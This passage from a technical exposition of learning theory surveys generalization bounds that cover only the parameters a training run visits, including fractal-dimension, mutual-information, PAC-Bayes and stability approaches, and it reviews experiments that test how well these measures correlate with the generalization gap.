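The guarantee for a judge is similarly limited because it assumes that future prompts and responses come from the same source as the sample. Changing the model the judge monitors, or even that model's system prompt, changes the source, so Lamb and colleagues require a new calculation.

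## Covering only the parameters that training visits

We can try to shrink the set that needs covering instead of compressing the trained network. A training run of T steps visits only about T parameter settings in the ball, which form the training path. A bound on the largest generalization gap along this path holds wherever training stops, even if we choose the stopping point after seeing the results. The path is also far smaller than the sets for which uniform bounds are known to be vacuous.

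### Dimension as a rate of growth

A smooth curve of length 1 needs about 1/(2r) balls of radius r to cover it, whether it lies in a plane or in a million dimensions. Halving r doubles this number, while for a d-dimensional ball it multiplies the number by about 2ᵈ. The box-counting dimension, also known as the Minkowski dimension, measures this rate of growth:

dim = the limit of log N(r) / log(1/r) as r shrinks to zero

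If the ratio keeps fluctuating, the definition uses its upper limit. The dimension is 1 for a smooth curve and d for a ball in d-dimensional space, and it can be a fraction. The path of Brownian motion, in which random noise pushes a point equally in all directions, is so jagged that it has dimension 2 in any space with two or more dimensions.

For small r, log N(r) is roughly dim·log(1/r), so the dimension takes the place of d in the covering bound. Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues (2020), in *Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks*, proved a bound of this kind. For a loss between 0 and 1 and large enough n, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting on the path satisfies

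|L(θ) − L̂(θ)| ≤ √( (2·dim·log(nK²) + log(1/δ)) / n )

Here dim is an upper limit on the path's dimension that holds for every possible training set. The logarithm comes from using a cover of radius 1/(K√n). With dim = 2, K = 1,000,000, n = 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.056, regardless of how many parameters the network has.

Şimşekli and colleagues bound the dimension by modeling training as a continuous random process with heavy-tailed noise, in which large jumps are much more common than under a normal distribution. The dimension of such a path is at most the tail index of the noise, a number between 0 and 2. Heavier tails have a lower index and so give a smaller bound on the dimension, because the path then consists of tight clusters separated by jumps.

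The theorem does not specify how large n must be. The dimension describes the path as r goes to zero, but the proof depends on the number of grid points at one particular radius. A curve can wind through a ball so densely that its cover at that radius is nearly as large as the ball's.

### Why the path needs an extra term

The path depends on the training data, so the grid points that cover it are not fixed in advance and the union bound does not apply to them. One solution, used in the theorem above, is to cover the paths for all possible training sets together, since their union is fixed. The theorem assumes that there are only countably many possible examples. But a union of countably many small sets can still need a very large cover. For example, the ball contains only countably many points with rational coordinates, and each has dimension 0, but covering all of them is as hard as covering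 the whole ball. The theorem excludes such cases with a regularity condition on the union, which is a strong assumption about training.

If a path of 100,000 training steps were a list of parameter settings chosen independently of the data, the finite-class bound on the generalisation gap would be 0.012 with 50,000 examples. The Inception network that memorised random labels on CIFAR-10 had a gap of 0.90, so nearly all of that gap must come from the dependence between its path and the data.

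A second theorem by Şimşekli and colleagues measures this dependence by a factor A. They assume that any event about the empirical losses and any event about which grid cells the path enters occur together with at most A times the probability they would have if independent. A simplified version of the argument then gives

P( some visited grid point has a gap above t ) ≤ A · 2·exp(−2nt²) · (average number of visited grid points)

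so log A is added to the logarithm of the cover's size. The full theorem, whose originally published version contained a mistake, has a larger logarithmic factor. In the example above it gives 0.60 instead of 0.056, even with A = 1. The paper concedes that the assumption is hard to verify.

Later work uses the total mutual information I, the logarithm of the largest such factor over all events that involve the data and the path. Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, prove bounds of this form. For a path of T steps, a cover that contains every step gives

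largest gap ≤ 2·√(2·log T / n) + 3·√( (I + log(1/δ)) / (2n) )

For the random-label network, again with 100,000 steps, this requires I to be at least about 8,000, while log T is only 11.5. The value of I can be infinite, for example when the data are continuous and training involves no randomness, because the path can then reveal an exact property of the sample that an independent sample would match with probability zero.

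### PAC-Bayes bounds on whole paths

*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) names two current ways to handle the dependence, PAC-Bayes bounds on random sets and stability.

The PAC-Bayes approach comes from Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory*. Their prior is a distribution over whole sets of parameter settings, and their posterior is the distribution of paths that training produces from the actual sample. The usual Rademacher bound holds for any fixed set, and moving from the prior to the posterior adds a KL term, as it does for single models. With probability at least 1 − δ,

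average largest gap ≤ 2·(average Rademacher complexity of the path) + 6·√( (KL + log(2/δ)) / (2n) )

Apart from technical conditions, this argument requires only a bounded loss. A cover of the path then bounds its Rademacher complexity. To replace the covering number with the dimension, Dupuis and colleagues need a further assumption. They assume either that log N(r)/log(1/r) approaches its limit at a rate that does not depend on n, or that the loss is Lipschitz and the distribution of paths converges, as n grows, to one that does not depend on the data.

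The prior that minimises the average KL term is the average of the posteriors over all possible samples. Computing it would require the unknown data distribution.

For Langevin dynamics, however, the KL term has a formula. This is gradient descent in continuous time with normally distributed noise of strength σ added to every parameter. If the prior is the path that the noise would produce alone, then

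KL = (1/(2σ²)) · ∫₀ᵀ (average squared length of the gradient at time t) dt

where T is now the training time. Suppose that the average squared length is 1, T = 10 and σ = 0.1. Then KL is 500, and with 50,000 examples the second term of the bound is 0.43. But in a network with a million parameters, this noise alone would move the parameter vector by about 316, while the gradients move it by at most about 10 on average. With σ = 0.01 the noise still moves it by about 32, and the term rises to 4.2. Ordinary training doesn't add such noise. Leroux and colleagues report that no usable bound on the dependence term is known for stochastic gradient descent or Adam, the optimisers that people actually use.

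### Stability of the path

Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, avoid the information term by assuming that the path is stable. Suppose we train twice with the same random choices, but replace J of the n examples the second time. For any setting picked from one path, the other path must contain a setting whose loss on any example differs from the first setting's by at most Jβ, averaged over the random choices.

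To use this, divide the sample into groups of J examples. If we replace one group with fresh examples and retrain, the new path is independent of the old group. The old group then acts as new data for that path, and the usual Rademacher argument applies with J examples instead of n. Stability limits the error from switching paths, so that

average largest gap ≤ 2·(average Rademacher complexity of the path on J fresh examples) + 2Jβ

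A larger J reduces the first term and increases the second. At the best J, the bound is of order β^(1/3), up to a factor that depends on the path's complexity. If β falls like 1/n, the bound falls like n^(−1/3), more slowly than the usual n^(−1/2). The bound also holds only on average over samples, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound holds with high probability. The versions that use a dimension or another geometric measure also need a bounded loss that is Lipschitz along the path.

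Foster and colleagues' earlier stability approach (2019) did not account for the randomness of training, and its complexity measure would require exponentially many training runs to evaluate. The newer assumption is easier to work with, but provable values of β are still large. For smooth, convex, Lipschitz losses, Tuci and colleagues derive a β of order T²/n in the worst case. With T = 500 steps and n = 50,000 examples, this is 5 before constants.

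### Estimating the dimension from a training run

Counting the balls that cover a path in a million dimensions at ever smaller radii is infeasible, so researchers estimate the dimension indirectly. Şimşekli and colleagues estimated the tail index of the noise for VGG image networks with 4 to 19 layers and between 1.3 and 20 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. The index was strongly correlated with the gap between training and test accuracy. The four-layer network had by far the fewest parameters but the highest index and the largest gap. Some estimates exceeded 2, the largest possible tail index, and the researchers attributed this to the estimator.

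In *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2021), Birdal, Lou and colleagues instead estimated dimension using persistent homology, which tracks how separate pieces of a set of points merge as balls around the points grow. The distances at which pieces merge correspond to the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest tree that connects all the points. If m points are spread over a set of dimension D, the tree's total length grows like m^((D−1)/D), so it stays constant on a line segment and grows like √m in a square. If the logarithm of the length plotted against log m has slope s, the estimated dimension is 1/(1 − s). For bounded sets, this dimension equals the box-counting dimension. Birdal and colleagues found that their estimates correlated highly with the generalization gap.

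*Generalization Bounds with Data-dependent Fractal Dimensions* (2023) measures the distance between two parameter settings by the average absolute difference in their losses on the training examples. This removes the need for a Lipschitz constant, and the paper reports better correlations. *Fractal Structure and Generalization Properties of Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2021) replaces the path with the long-run distribution of the parameters, which a real training run may never reach.

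These theorems do not match the experiments, because a real path is a finite set of points and every finite set has dimension 0. Andreeva and colleagues therefore prove bounds that use the length E of the spanning tree directly. At most 1 + 2E/r points of the path can be more than r apart from each other, so a small E implies a small cover. Choosing r = 1/(2K√n) replaces log T with log(1 + 4K√n·E). They also prove a bound with positive magnitude, which measures roughly how many distinct points the path seems to have at a given scale. In their experiments on vision transformers and graph networks, both measures correlated with the gap better than the estimated dimensions did.

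However, the geometry can change the bound only slightly. With 5,000 steps and 50,000 examples, the term containing log T is 0.037, so a shorter tree can reduce the bound by at most that much. If tree length predicts gaps larger than this, something else must explain it, perhaps a link between the shape of the path and its dependence on the data.

### Where the correlations break down

In *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the persistent-homology experiments with six learning rates and six batch sizes. They trained each network to convergence, then recorded 5,000 further steps. The table gives rank correlations with the generalisation gap, where 1 means the two quantities always rise together and −1 means one always falls as the other rises.

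| Network and data | Dimension, from weights | Dimension, from losses | Norm of final weights | Learning rate ÷ batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, house prices | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 7 layers, house prices | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

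On the image datasets, the ratio of learning rate to batch size predicts the gap better than either dimension does, even though it is known before training starts. The learning rate also affects how far apart successive parameter settings are, so it could influence both the dimensions and the gap. Tan and colleagues tested this by fixing the batch size and controlling for the learning rate. In about two thirds of cases, the dimension based on weights then had no statistically significant correlation with the gap. The dimension based on losses did better on MNIST, but on house prices its correlation often became negative, down to −0.82.

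They also made networks generalise badly on purpose by training them first on random labels and then on the true ones. For a five-layer MNIST network and a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, this increased the generalisation gap but lowered both dimensions, while AlexNet behaved as the theory predicts. When they varied a network's width on CIFAR-100, neither dimension followed the gap.

These failures don't contradict the theorems, because a larger dependence term can outweigh a smaller dimension. Tan and colleagues suggest that this term may dominate, or that the networks violate the theorems' assumptions. They found no pattern that explains when the dimension works. The objection about finite paths doesn't apply to the newer measures of Andreeva and colleagues, but a correlation between those measures and the gap could still arise because the learning rate affects both.

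### Filling in every term

Tuci and colleagues calculated what they describe as the first full estimate of a bound on the largest gap along a path. They trained a vision transformer and a graph network to convergence, then trained each for another 500 steps on new data. Since Lipschitz constants were too expensive to compute, they used the number of steps instead of a geometric measure:

2·√(2·log T / J) + 2Jβ

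The bounds on the gap in error rate ranged from 48% to 105%, while the measured gaps ranged from 4.6% to 12.8%. Six of the eight bounds were below 100%, and both the bounds and the gaps tended to be smaller for smaller β. The published bounds use values of J from 50 to 250. Choosing the best J in the same formula would lower them to between 35% and 72%.

The estimates of β are a more serious problem. The assumption concerns the largest difference in loss on any possible example. Checking only 500 held-out examples therefore makes the estimate optimistic, as acknowledged in the paper. Under the zero-one loss, the largest difference on those examples is either 0 or 1. The experiments replaced 50 examples and averaged over five random seeds, so if one of the five comparisons had a largest difference of 1, β would be at least 1/(5 × 50) = 0.004, about seven times the largest published value.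 The published values therefore appear to be based on the average difference over the held-out examples instead of the largest. With β = 0.004, the bound is 1.39 even at the best J.

Using the 500 held-out examples directly would give a stronger guarantee. Training doesn't use these examples, so the 500 settings on the path are a fixed list that doesn't depend on them. The finite-class bound then gives 95% confidence that the held-out error rate is within 10 percentage points of the true error rate at every step.
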